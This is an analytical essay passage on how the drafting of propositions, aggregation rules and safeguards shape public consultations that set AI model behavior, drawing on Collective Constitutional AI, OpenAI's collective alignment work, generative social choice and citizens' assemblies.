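| "Or" | 244 | 3 of 7 for each trait, 5 of 7 for at least one | 57% | 44% |

The arithmetic was the same in both versions of each questionnaire, yet people were 16 and 13 percentage points more willing to accept the favorable verdict. That verdict came from counting the traits separately in the "and" experiment and together in the "or" experiment. Bonnefon suggests that people worry more about wrongly denying praise than wrongly giving it, and more about wrongly condemning someone than wrongly sparing them. Everyone saw the favorable version first, which may have influenced the results, though he thinks this unlikely.

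These participants judged how to combine other people's answers, so the experiments don't show that the wording would change their own answers to the premises. The experiments are more relevant to a group that follows Kornhauser and Sager's suggestion and votes on the procedure itself, because whoever words that question could influence which procedure wins.

Discussion can also change opinions. Bonnefon describes experiments published by Kameda in 1991, in which some groups discussed a case one element at a time and others focused on the overall verdict. Participants who disagreed with their group's judgment changed their minds more, and agreed more with the final judgment, when their group had discussed the elements. If a panel discussed X and Y before voting, some opponents of parental access might come to accept it, and the drafter would then have changed opinions as well as how the group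 combined them.

A drafter might also use language models to predict how wording will change the answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. A model can predict these effects without predicting any individual's answers correctly.

In other cases, wording changes the numbers without changing which side is ahead. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys of Americans' views on AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The positive share varied widely but was smaller than the negative share in all five surveys.

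The leading side in a survey may fall short of a majority, however. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 9% had a positive view of AI, as in Pew's, but Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten thought AI does more harm than good. A proposal that needed more than half of all respondents to say "more harm than good" would therefore pass in the Quinnipiac poll and fail in the Gallup one. The two surveys also differed in date and method, so wording may not explain the whole gap. On a yes-or-no ballot, people who had chosen a middle answer would have to pick a side, and in the Gallup survey they could decide the result. Claims X and Y have even narrower margins, since each would fail if a change of wording lowered its support by slightly more than five percentage points.

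## Who writes the propositions when the public is consulted on AI

In real consultations on AI, the drafters are usually researchers who work at or with the company that will train the model. They choose the first questions, edit what the public suggests and turn the results into rules.

### Choosing the voters and the first statements

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, the resulting language model was the first trained on principles collected from the public. They trained it with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to prefer the ones that fit better.

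A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though it could not match them by race. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this requirement attracted spam. The researchers assumed the requirement would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But knowing of a product is much less demanding than reading about it and discussing it, and the requirement excluded people who ignore AI news but still have to deal with chatbots.

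Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. They could vote on existing rules or add their own for others to vote on (Anthropic 2023). The researchers wrote the first 21 rules as "seed" statements and based seven of them on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The instructions nevertheless told participants that the rules came from "people like you". In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and suggested things outside the scope of the exercise.

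Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The lists in the paper's appendix partly support this. Nine of the 21 seeds are recognizable in the final constitution, about the same proportion as for all the statements on the ballot. But five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers report that the public's constitution and Anthropic's share about half their ideas, and some of that overlap therefore comes from seeds taken from Anthropic's constitution.

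Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The paper gives an average of 34, which appears to be the number of votes per submitted statement.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

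They also deleted "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model couldn't report anything. That was a technical judgment, but it took a policy question off the agenda. An AI agent with access to email can now report illegal activity.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, one with about two thirds of the voters and the other with the rest. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

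score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

This "group-aware consensus" gives a low score to any statement that one group dislikes, however popular it is with the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72.

The scores had no natural cutoff. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so the statement in the example would have just missed it. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length because they were using the same training method for both and worried it might fail on an unfamiliar kind of list. They acknowledge that they could have chosen another threshold, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

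Next, three people merged similar statements by hand. Participants had asked for an AI that is "kind, honest, and helpful" in one statement, for one that is kind, honest and objective in another, and just for kindness in a third. The merged version, which nobody voted on, includes all four qualities.

Finally, the researchers rewrote every statement as an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but the new form turns absolute rules into relative ones. Under one seed statement, the AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty. Under the final principle, the model should choose the response that "least endorses" them, which can be a response that endorses some cruelty if the alternative endorses more.

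Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff, the merging and the rewriting could weaken the claim that the 75 principles represent the public's views.

### What the vote left to the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Neither result shows that the models follow their principles, which the researchers did not measure directly. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

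A few conversations illustrate how the principles may have affected behavior. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one, while the model with the public constitution declined. The public constitution includes a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". The people who voted for the statement behind that principle were not asked about scary stories and may have been thinking of menacing machines.

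The vote also didn't settle what the model should do when principles conflict. One principle favors the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", and another favors the least dangerous or hateful response. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and wrote that future work would need much more human input on them.

The scoring method probably made this gap larger. It favors values that nearly everyone shares, and a statement that ranks one value above another tends to divide people, so it gets a low score. Participants voted on a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and on another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed because the groups did not agree on them. None of the eight seed statements that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial survived intact, though one principle does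 mention conspiracy theories.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from training on a simple list of principles. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the new document explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and discusses how to balance conflicting interests. A consultation that only asks people to agree or disagree with one-line rules would miss much of what such a document contains.

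### OpenAI's survey of responses

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an OpenAI survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. The survey asked mainly about particular outputs. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

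Participants reviewed responses to prompts rather than the Spec itself. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, OpenAI supplied four responses, three generated to cover different realistic opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the responses, known as rubrics, and wrote their own. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behavior and proposed rules.

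To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses by the Spec's rules. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the model doing the ranking. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its models should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply in quite different ways.

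OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested which ones brought the Spec-based ranking closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

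Someone has to draft the rules in either case, because many rules can fit the same rankings. If most people prefer a response that declines to write an insulting poem about a senator, they may object to insults, to political content or to attacks on named individuals. Each reason would give a different rule for the next request. The therapy panel voted directly on the rule, but that vote didn't show the panel's reasons either. Written explanations narrow the choice, but OpenAI admits that deciding whether comments on single conversations support a general rule "is not an exact science."

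OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered questions the survey didn't cover, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI was also less likely to adopt proposals that affected rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and lists this as a limitation of the study.

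In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as a kind of public feedback that the company was still investing in.

### AI agents that take part for people

Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a process in which people don't vote on the propositions themselves. In a study published in November, 746 participants had AI agents deliberate about AI policy on their behalf. The participants were influencing general policies rather than choosing between particular outputs.

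In experiments with made-up personas, the agents reliably moved policies toward the preferences they represented. But agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. Two people with the same opinions could therefore affect the result differently because of how they prompted their agents or how the organizers designed the discussion.

Most participants would rather have taken part in person, but they preferred the agents to a simpler alternative in which everyone gives their views to a single AI model. Direct participation scored higher than the single model on satisfaction and fairness, and the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the fairness gap.

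Prabhu suggests that agents could also help with policy choices that depend on private information companies and governments can't readily share. Using agents this way would give the organizer unusual power over the agenda. A person might learn that their agent had accepted a policy but never see the propositions that led to it.

| Process | What people judged | Who set the questions | Who wrote the rules |
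|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | General principles | Researchers at first, then participants, subject to moderation | Researchers, from the public's statements |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Particular responses, and criteria for judging them | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria | Researchers and a language model, subject to internal review |
| Prabhu's agents, 2026 | General policies, through AI agents | Researchers, who designed the process | AI agents shaped the policies in discussion |

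### Where the formal results apply

People in Collective Constitutional AI voted on each principle separately, so the principles resemble premises, and some of the theory applies directly to the vote.

Group-aware consensus, for example, violates independence, because votes on other statements can decide whether a statement passes. Suppose that 86% of voters agree with a statement and that Polis divides the voters into two equal groups. If everyone in one group agrees and 72% of the other group do, the score is 0.72 and the statement misses the cutoff of 0.723. If Polis instead divides the voters so that 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74 and the statement passes. Polis forms the groups using votes on all the statements, so adding or removing other statements can change the result even if nobody changes their mind.

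The limit of 95 ideas has a similar effect. A drafter who adds several very popular statements can push a less popular one off the end of the list. The procedure therefore lacks what Dietrich calls basic resistance.

Nehring's arithmetic about quotas also applies here. Given the sizes of the two groups, at least 82% of all voters must agree with a statement for it to reach the cutoff. The minimum occurs when everyone in the smaller group agrees and 72% of the larger group do. At most 18% of voters therefore withhold agreement from any given statement, so at least 64% agree with both of any two. But with six statements, the voters who withhold agreement from at least one could make up the whole electorate. The constitution has 75 principles, so strong support for each of them doesn't guarantee that anyone supports them all.

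Even with the votes the researchers published, it is hard to tell whether opinions really were spread out like that. Each person voted on about 38 of the 275 statements. If Polis had picked statements at random, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair, which is far too few to show how views combine.

### Where a trained model breaks the analogy

Ana, Ben and Cleo agreed on how their premises determined the verdict. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI didn't vote on such a rule, and nobody wrote one down afterwards. The model learned some way of weighing the principles against one another, and the weighing can differ from one request to the next. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares models to judges, who also have to interpret general principles in cases that nobody foresaw. But unlike contract law, a list of 75 principles doesn't specify which combinations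 settle the verdict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a constitution as the result of combining people's preferences over principles, which still leaves someone to use discretion when the principles conflict.

The theorems about reversals compare a verdict derived from premises with the majority's own verdict. Neither exists here, because no verdict follows logically from the principles and participants didn't vote on how the assistant should respond to particular requests.

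Repeating a premise changes nothing in logic, but in Constitutional AI a drafter can give an idea more weight in training by including it in several principles, which is why Huang and colleagues merged duplicates. Anthropic's constitution at the time used the word "harmless" six times. Two constitutions can therefore be logically equivalent and still produce different models. The generality of the principles also matters. According to *C3AI*, Kundu and colleagues found in earlier experiments that a few broad principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behavior.

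OpenAI's survey is closer to the conclusion-based procedure, since people ranked the responses directly. The drafter influences the result mainly by choosing the prompts and the candidate responses.

### Adding a near-copy of a response

Halpern and colleagues describe a version of agenda manipulation that works on outputs. Many companies train models on human comparisons of responses. They fit a "reward model", which scores responses to predict which ones people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. If data is unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, a standard version of this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, the points system that picked the neutral tone in an earlier example.

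The Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose six out of ten people want the assistant to answer a question and four want it to refuse. With only those two responses, the answer wins by six to four. Now someone adds a second refusal that says the same thing slightly less well. With three responses, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. If everyone ranks the first refusal above the second, the first refusal beats the answer by 14 points to 12.

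| | Six people | Four people | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | First | Third | 12 |
| Refusal | Second | First | 14 |
| Clumsier refusal | Third | Second | 4 |

The refusal now wins, although six of the ten people still prefer the answer to either refusal.

This can happen without any intent to manipulate. Language models tend to produce many variations of the same few responses, so how many versions of a response appear in the training data may reflect how the model generates text rather than what people want. Later training can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior.

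OpenAI's collective alignment survey was less exposed to this problem because OpenAI generated three of the four responses to differ from one another. OpenAI also used the rankings to propose changes to a document, so the result about reward models applies to the survey only by analogy.

### Guarantees that are still missing

Copies would be less of a problem if companies used voting rules that guarantee some protection against them. Halpern and colleagues discuss one such rule, the "maximal lottery", which picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture of responses beats it on average in head-to-head votes. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the result, but adding a copy with even a tiny difference can.

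Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They observe that some methods for aligning AI with people's values collect and combine those values in simple, improvised ways, "without axiomatic considerations", meaning that nobody has checked which formal conditions the methods meet, such as never overruling a unanimous opinion. They consider it unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from systems as complex and random as language models, and would instead count how often a system breaks each condition. For instance, a tester could generate responses with and without the public's input and count how often people prefer the response generated without it.

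Tests of this kind take people's stated preferences as given, so they could show that an AI model disregards what people said, but not that a drafter had shaped what people were able to say. In Bachmann and colleagues' model, the company that builds the system has a separate role from the stakeholders whose preferences count, because it decides how the system responds to all of them.

Guarantees are also hard to get when researchers train neural networks to act as voting rules. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review experiments in which networks predicted the winners under a known voting rule very accurately but often broke the conditions that define the rule, especially when opinions differed from those in the training data. They list as an open problem how to certify that a learned rule meets such conditions, beyond testing it on examples. They also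 ask who should choose the conditions and decide how much each one counts, which is similar to asking who should draft the propositions, but applies to the voting rule itself.

### Drafting power without a proven reversal

Nobody appears to have shown that different propositions would have reversed a public verdict on how an AI system should behave. The experiment with two constitutions shows that changing the principles can change a model's behavior, as with the scary story. But the public supplied most of one constitution and Anthropic wrote the other, so the experiment didn't hold opinions constant while changing only the questions.

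In a proper test, researchers would ask one group of people to vote on two equivalent lists of propositions, train a model on each result, and ask the same people which model's responses they preferred. OpenAI's published dataset might allow a simpler first attempt, because the same participants ranked responses and scored criteria. Researchers could check whether the criteria that most people endorsed ever favor a response that most people ranked lower. They would first have to choose a rule for turning scores on criteria into a ranking, and that choice could affect what they found.

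The evidence that organizers have drafting power is much stronger. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderation cut the list of statements by about three quarters, and a cutoff based on the length of a company document removed more than half of the rest. OpenAI chose every prompt and response that its participants saw and made the final decision on every rule. The organizers disclosed these facts themselves. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and code behind their constitution, and say they tried to avoid editorializing.

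Neither account contains any sign that someone chose a wording to get a particular result, but both come from the organizers, who would be the least likely to report it.

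## Whether safeguards limit the drafter's power

An organizer can let participants, a language model or an outside panel draft the propositions. Or it can write them itself and publish enough information for others to check whether a different ballot would have changed the verdict.

### Letting participants write the propositions

When participants can add propositions, a drafter can't keep an awkward one off the ballot by not writing it. Suppose the company in the satire example asks only about satire of party L (A) and equal treatment of the two parties (E). The answers imply that the assistant is not allowed to mock party R. A participant who finds this suspicious can add a proposition about satire of R (B), which then gets 670 of the 1,000 votes.

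The extra question exposes the contradiction but doesn't resolve it. Majorities now accept A and B and reject E, so someone has to decide which of the three judgments to set aside. That decision determines the policy, just as the choice of questions did before.

Organizers also control what happens to the submissions. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, moderators removed about three quarters of them, and nobody voted on the merged versions of the rest.

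*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that decentralizes drafting. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and writes opinions on their behalf. An agent can also propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents rank all the statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, picks the winner. A new statement stays in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents move it.

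To test this design, the researchers used other methods to produce statements from the opinions in 10 deliberations. Two language models judged which statements represented each user better. The website's winning statements beat a statement written by a single model in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. When a model wrote 15 candidates and the agents only ranked them, the winning candidates did so in 24% and 36%. These results favor open drafting, although the website's statements had developed over weeks and no users took part in the judging.

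Users seldom checked what their agents wrote. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site, only 8 ever revised an opinion. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview began with the same phrase, so participants may have contributed less to the drafting than the design suggests.

### Generative social choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, let a language model write the statements but limit what it can leave out. Their method turns free-text opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement expresses a whole viewpoint. It relies on two kinds of request to the model:

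- A **discriminative query** predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people, so each statement should represent 20. The method first generates the statement whose 20th highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets those people aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

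The result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If everyone in a group of at least 20 people would give a statement at least a certain rating, then at least one of them must rate their own assigned statement that highly too. This applies to any such group and any statement, even one that nobody has written.

This is because the whole group is still waiting when the first member of such a group is about to receive a statement, so the model could produce the statement they all like. Whatever it produces must have a 20th highest rating at least as high as that statement's. Since the method assigns each statement to the people who like it most, the first member rates the one they receive at least that highly.

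In the satire example, a slate of four would have to include all three policies that anyone supports, because each camp is larger than a quarter of the population and only its own policy satisfies it fully. The organizer can't leave out any camp's policy, and nobody derives a policy from separate answers. But the slate describes the disagreement without settling which policy the assistant should follow.

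A later version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote five statements about abortion based on the views of 100 US residents. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 said the same of theirs. Much of the success therefore came from the model and the matching, and less came from the procedure.

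Whoever sets the number of statements on the slate also decides how many people must share a view before it has a claim to a place. With five statements the threshold is 20% of participants, and with ten it is 10%. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces this number with a limit on total words, which the organizer still chooses. If 80 people share 160 words, any 10 who agree can claim a statement of up to 20 words. If nine people in ten hold one view, that view gets nine tenths of the space.

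### How much power moves to the prompt

The original guarantee assumes the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. Boehmer and his co-authors worked out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most one level, but a generated statement may have only 80% as many supporters as the best possible one. A group then has to be a quarter larger to have a claim, and its members may all get statements up to two levels worse than one they could have agreed on.

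Nobody can check the 80% figure in practice, because nobody knows the best possible statement. But Fish and her co-authors could test the predictions, and they found that GPT-4o put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time and was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Newer models should do better, which would strengthen the guarantee without any change to the method.

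In tests on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for a city in Kentucky, Boehmer and colleagues found that their slates scored higher on average than four alternatives. But GPT-4o supplied the scores, and its predictions with the scoring prompt correlated only weakly with its predictions with the prompt used to build the slates. On one set of reviews, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored 3.15 out of 6, while one it wrote in a single step after reading them scored 2.75. A plausible slate can therefore come largely from the model's training rather than from what people wrote.

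The prompt also affects what a model writes from the same opinions. Low and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the position most people would endorse with one that pressed for specifics. Two models judged how easily a policymaker could act on the results, using a five-point scale. The average score rose from 1.8 to 3.9 with one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with the other when the prompt pressed for specifics. The judges disagreed about whether the specific version also represented people better. One preferred it in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so a drafter's evaluation can depend on which model judges it.

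Models also tend to underrepresent unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how 18 models summarized 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people who thought their opinion was in the minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI, while randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002. The scores came from a trained model that agreed only moderately with human judges.

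A designer can make a consensus statement depend less on the prompt. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate collective decision. The method can, for instance, choose tokens to make the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible, but someone still has to choose that goal.

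Fish and colleagues propose a check called "trust, but verify" that doesn't require trust in the model. Participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organizer adopts the slate only if the votes on those statements reveal no large group that the slate leaves out. The votes therefore decide whether the slate is adopted, but the check catches an omission only if some participant wrote the missing statement.

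### An AI that drafts and revises policy

In a study by Anthis, Prabhu and colleagues, each AI agent interviewed a person and then argued about policy on that person's behalf. The agents took turns to speak, and after each round a separate model, called the Policy Writer, produced or revised a draft.

In the first experiment, 1,000 groups of agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted 90% of the time in their own group's policy and 69% of the time in the policy of a group where they had no representative. More than 900 of the policies required human approval for some kind of action. Every group agreed so readily that the Policy Writer ended the discussion at the earliest possible round, which could mean that the consensus was real or that the text was general enough to please anyone.

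The researchers therefore switched to a task with more conflict, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. The agents could argue about the percentages, but the researchers had already written the four options.

In one version with 6,000 discussions, the final budget overlapped with a simulated person's preferred budget by 75% on average when their agent was in the group and 69% when it wasn't, so representation added about six percentage points. Speaking last instead of first in a group of five added nearly two points.

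The Policy Writer's instructions called for a policy that "reflects what the representatives said", but gave no rule for weighing their views. Under the same instructions, each revision was usually supposed to move at least one priority by ten points or more, unless the group clearly favored the current draft. A single change of that size is larger than the average effect of being represented. The researchers varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and models, but used the same model as Policy Writer throughout. The experiment therefore measures how participants can influence an AI drafter, but not how much the drafter influences the result.

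In these systems, the prompt and the model shape the draft, so drafting power has shifted to the people who choose them. One advantage over a human drafter is that an organizer can publish the prompt and run it again. Running several prompts and models on the same opinions would show which parts of a policy depend on the choice of prompt or model.

### Asking about both the reasons and the verdict

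A much simpler safeguard is to put the premises and the conclusion on the same ballot and publish any conflict. In the AI tutor example, participants would vote on two premises, that parents are entitled to know what their teenagers discuss and that teenagers would go on using the tutor openly, and on the conclusion that parents should be able to read the conversations. Each premise would get 55% support and the conclusion would get 20%. The company could still give parents access, but it couldn't plausibly say that the public wanted it to.

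Asking about C directly also tests the assumption that X and Y are enough to decide it. Anyone who accepts both but rejects C must have some other objection, such as wanting access only in emergencies, which a ballot with only X and Y would not reveal.

The drafter still chooses which conclusion to ask about. Suppose the satire ballot has A, E and "the assistant may satirize both parties". The answers to A and E imply that the assistant may satirize only L, which rules out satirizing both, and voters also reject that conclusion directly, 660 to 340. The company can report that reasons and verdict agree, even though 670 people would allow the satire of R that its policy forbids.

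Publishing complete anonymous ballots would help more than publishing totals. If A and B each get 670 of 1,000 votes, anywhere from 340 to 1,000 people could have given both the same answer, so readers would need the ballots to work out whether E would pass.

But showing X, Y and C together invites opponents of parental access to vote strategically, which could hide the conflict. An organizer could instead put the premises to one random group and the conclusion to another, but would then have no ballots covering all three. If a conflict appears, the group still needs a way to resolve it, such as a metavote.

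### Recounting with equivalent premises

An organizer can also work out the verdict under several equivalent sets of premises and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. The table shows the results for the original satire camps and for a new set of invented camps.

| Premises | 340 for both, 330 for L only, 330 for R only | 400 for both, 200 for L only, 200 for R only, 200 for neither |
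|---|---|---|
| A and B | Satire of both | Satire of both |
| A and E | Satire of L only | Satire of both |
| B and E | Satire of R only | Satire of both |
| What survives | Satire of at least one party | Satire of both |

With the original camps, no complete policy survives, and the organizer can report only that the assistant may mock at least one party, which everyone already believed. With the new camps, A, B and E each pass by 600 to 400, so the drafter's choice makes no difference.

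In general, let b be the share of people who favor satire of both, and let l, r and n be the shares who favor L only, R only and neither. Satire of both survives when b + l, b + r and b + n are all above one half. Adding the three inequalities shows that b must be above one quarter. Since r and n must each be above ½ − b, l must be less than b. By the same argument, r and n are also less than b, so a surviving policy always has more supporters than any other. This recount therefore never contradicts plurality voting over whole positions, but it often gives no verdict where plurality voting would produce a winner.

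A policy can survive the recount even if most people oppose it. With the new camps, 600 of the 1,000 people oppose satire of both, which a direct question about that policy would reveal but the recount wouldn't. In the earlier ballot with A, E and satire of both, the direct question showed no conflict, but a recount would have shown one. A careful organizer would therefore use both checks, the direct question to guard against splitting and the recount to guard against replacing one premise with another.

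The recount becomes harder to pass with more propositions. Three independent yes-or-no questions allow eight complete policies, and 840 different sets of three questions can identify them. A computer can easily check all 840, but few policies would pass. A policy passes only if its supporters form a majority when combined with the supporters of any three other policies. If three of the other policies have no supporters, the policy needs an outright majority on its own.

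Someone therefore has to pick a shorter list of premise sets worth checking. A person who dislikes a popular policy could defeat it by adding a contrived set to that list. The decision would then be left to whoever controls the assistant's default.

The recount also assumes that people would answer each new question as logic requires. To test that, the organizer would have to give each ballot to a separate random group.

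### Giving the drafting to a panel

Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, have tried several ways of choosing the question. In *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, Pfeffer (2024) argues that agenda-setters exercise substantial power by selecting issues and by framing them in ways that favor some solutions.

Sometimes a politician sets the question. Schmidt and Aitken report in *Citizens' Assemblies* that in 2019 Scotland's First Minister announced plans for a Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, along with the broad questions it would consider.

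Scotland's Climate Assembly, which brought together 106 people over seven weekends from November 2020, instead used a mixed panel called the Stewarding Group. Its members, listed in the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, included activists from Extinction Rebellion and an executive with 30 years in the energy industry. The group agreed to ask how Scotland should change to tackle the climate emergency "in an effective and fair way".

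Extinction Rebellion's representatives had campaigned for the assembly but resigned from the group around the time the assembly began, as one of them explained in Bella Caledonia's *If Citizens Assemblies are the way forward* (2020). Bella Caledonia's *How should Scotland change to tackle the climate emergency?* (2021) reports their complaint that the assembly was not hearing a wide enough range of evidence. It also objects that members had little room to question the government's target of net zero by 2045.

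These critics were a party to the dispute, but the Scottish Government's own research report describes a related problem. It found that the group's process for writing the question had worked well, but that the organizers then disagreed about what the question meant for the evidence and the members' tasks, including how closely to follow the targets in existing law. Late decisions about the design also limited the group's oversight. For a vote on AI behavior, a panel would likewise need to approve the premises, how they determine the verdict and how the organizer will count the answers, as well as the topic.

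Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, lets citizens choose the topics for its citizens' assemblies. G1000 (2019) describes a plan in which a permanent council of 24 citizens meets each September to choose topics for one to three assemblies that year. Separate groups of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, then discuss them, so neither the government nor the assembly members choose the topic. Česnulaitytė and her co-authors surveyed 289 deliberative processes for the OECD and listed only one case of this model.

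Bachmann and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They want a deliberative council, advised by experts, to decide questions such as how much weight each group's preferences should get, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. But someone still has to appoint the council or design the lottery that selects it.

An adversarial panel could also make the recount more practical. Each side would nominate the set of premises it prefers, and the organizer would report the verdicts that hold under every set. In the satire example, the likely nominations are A and E from supporters of the L-only policy, B and E from supporters of the R-only policy, and A and B from everyone else. The panel would need a referee to reject contrived sets, or any side could nominate one to block a policy it disliked.

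A panel can also choose the premises before anyone surveys opinion on them. Its members then can't use survey results to find premises that divide their opponents, though they may still guess which ones would. The choice of premises could reverse a verdict by accident, too. The assemblies mostly dealt with open-ended questions, so their experience is only indirect evidence about yes-or-no ballots.

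### New voting rules or disclosure

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Who still has power | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open submission | Leaving out a proposition | Moderators, and whoever resolves contradictions | Who drafts |
| Generative social choice | Leaving out a viewpoint that a large enough group shares | Whoever chooses the model, the prompt and the slate's length | The voting rule |
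| Asking about reasons and verdict | Splitting a question | Whoever chooses the verdict to ask about and responds to a conflict | Disclosure |
| Recounting with equivalent premises | Replacing one premise with another | Whoever lists the sets and controls the default | Disclosure, or the voting rule if the result is binding |
| Drafting panel | One person choosing premises for their effect | Whoever appoints the panel and carries out its plan | Who drafts |

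A company can ask about both reasons and verdict, or publish its ballots for others to recount, while still deciding by simple majority. These measures let other people object to a verdict that depends on the wording, but they don't stop the company from acting on it. If the company promises to act only on verdicts that a recount doesn't change, it has adopted a new voting rule and needs to say in advance what happens when no verdict meets that test. Supermajority quotas and plurality voting over whole positions also require new rules. Open submission, drafting panels and nested questions such as age limits can all work with majority voting.

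Disclosure works best when everyone answers the same short list of questions. In Collective Constitutional AI, each participant judged only a small share of the statements, so outsiders can't use the published votes to recount most combinations of statements.
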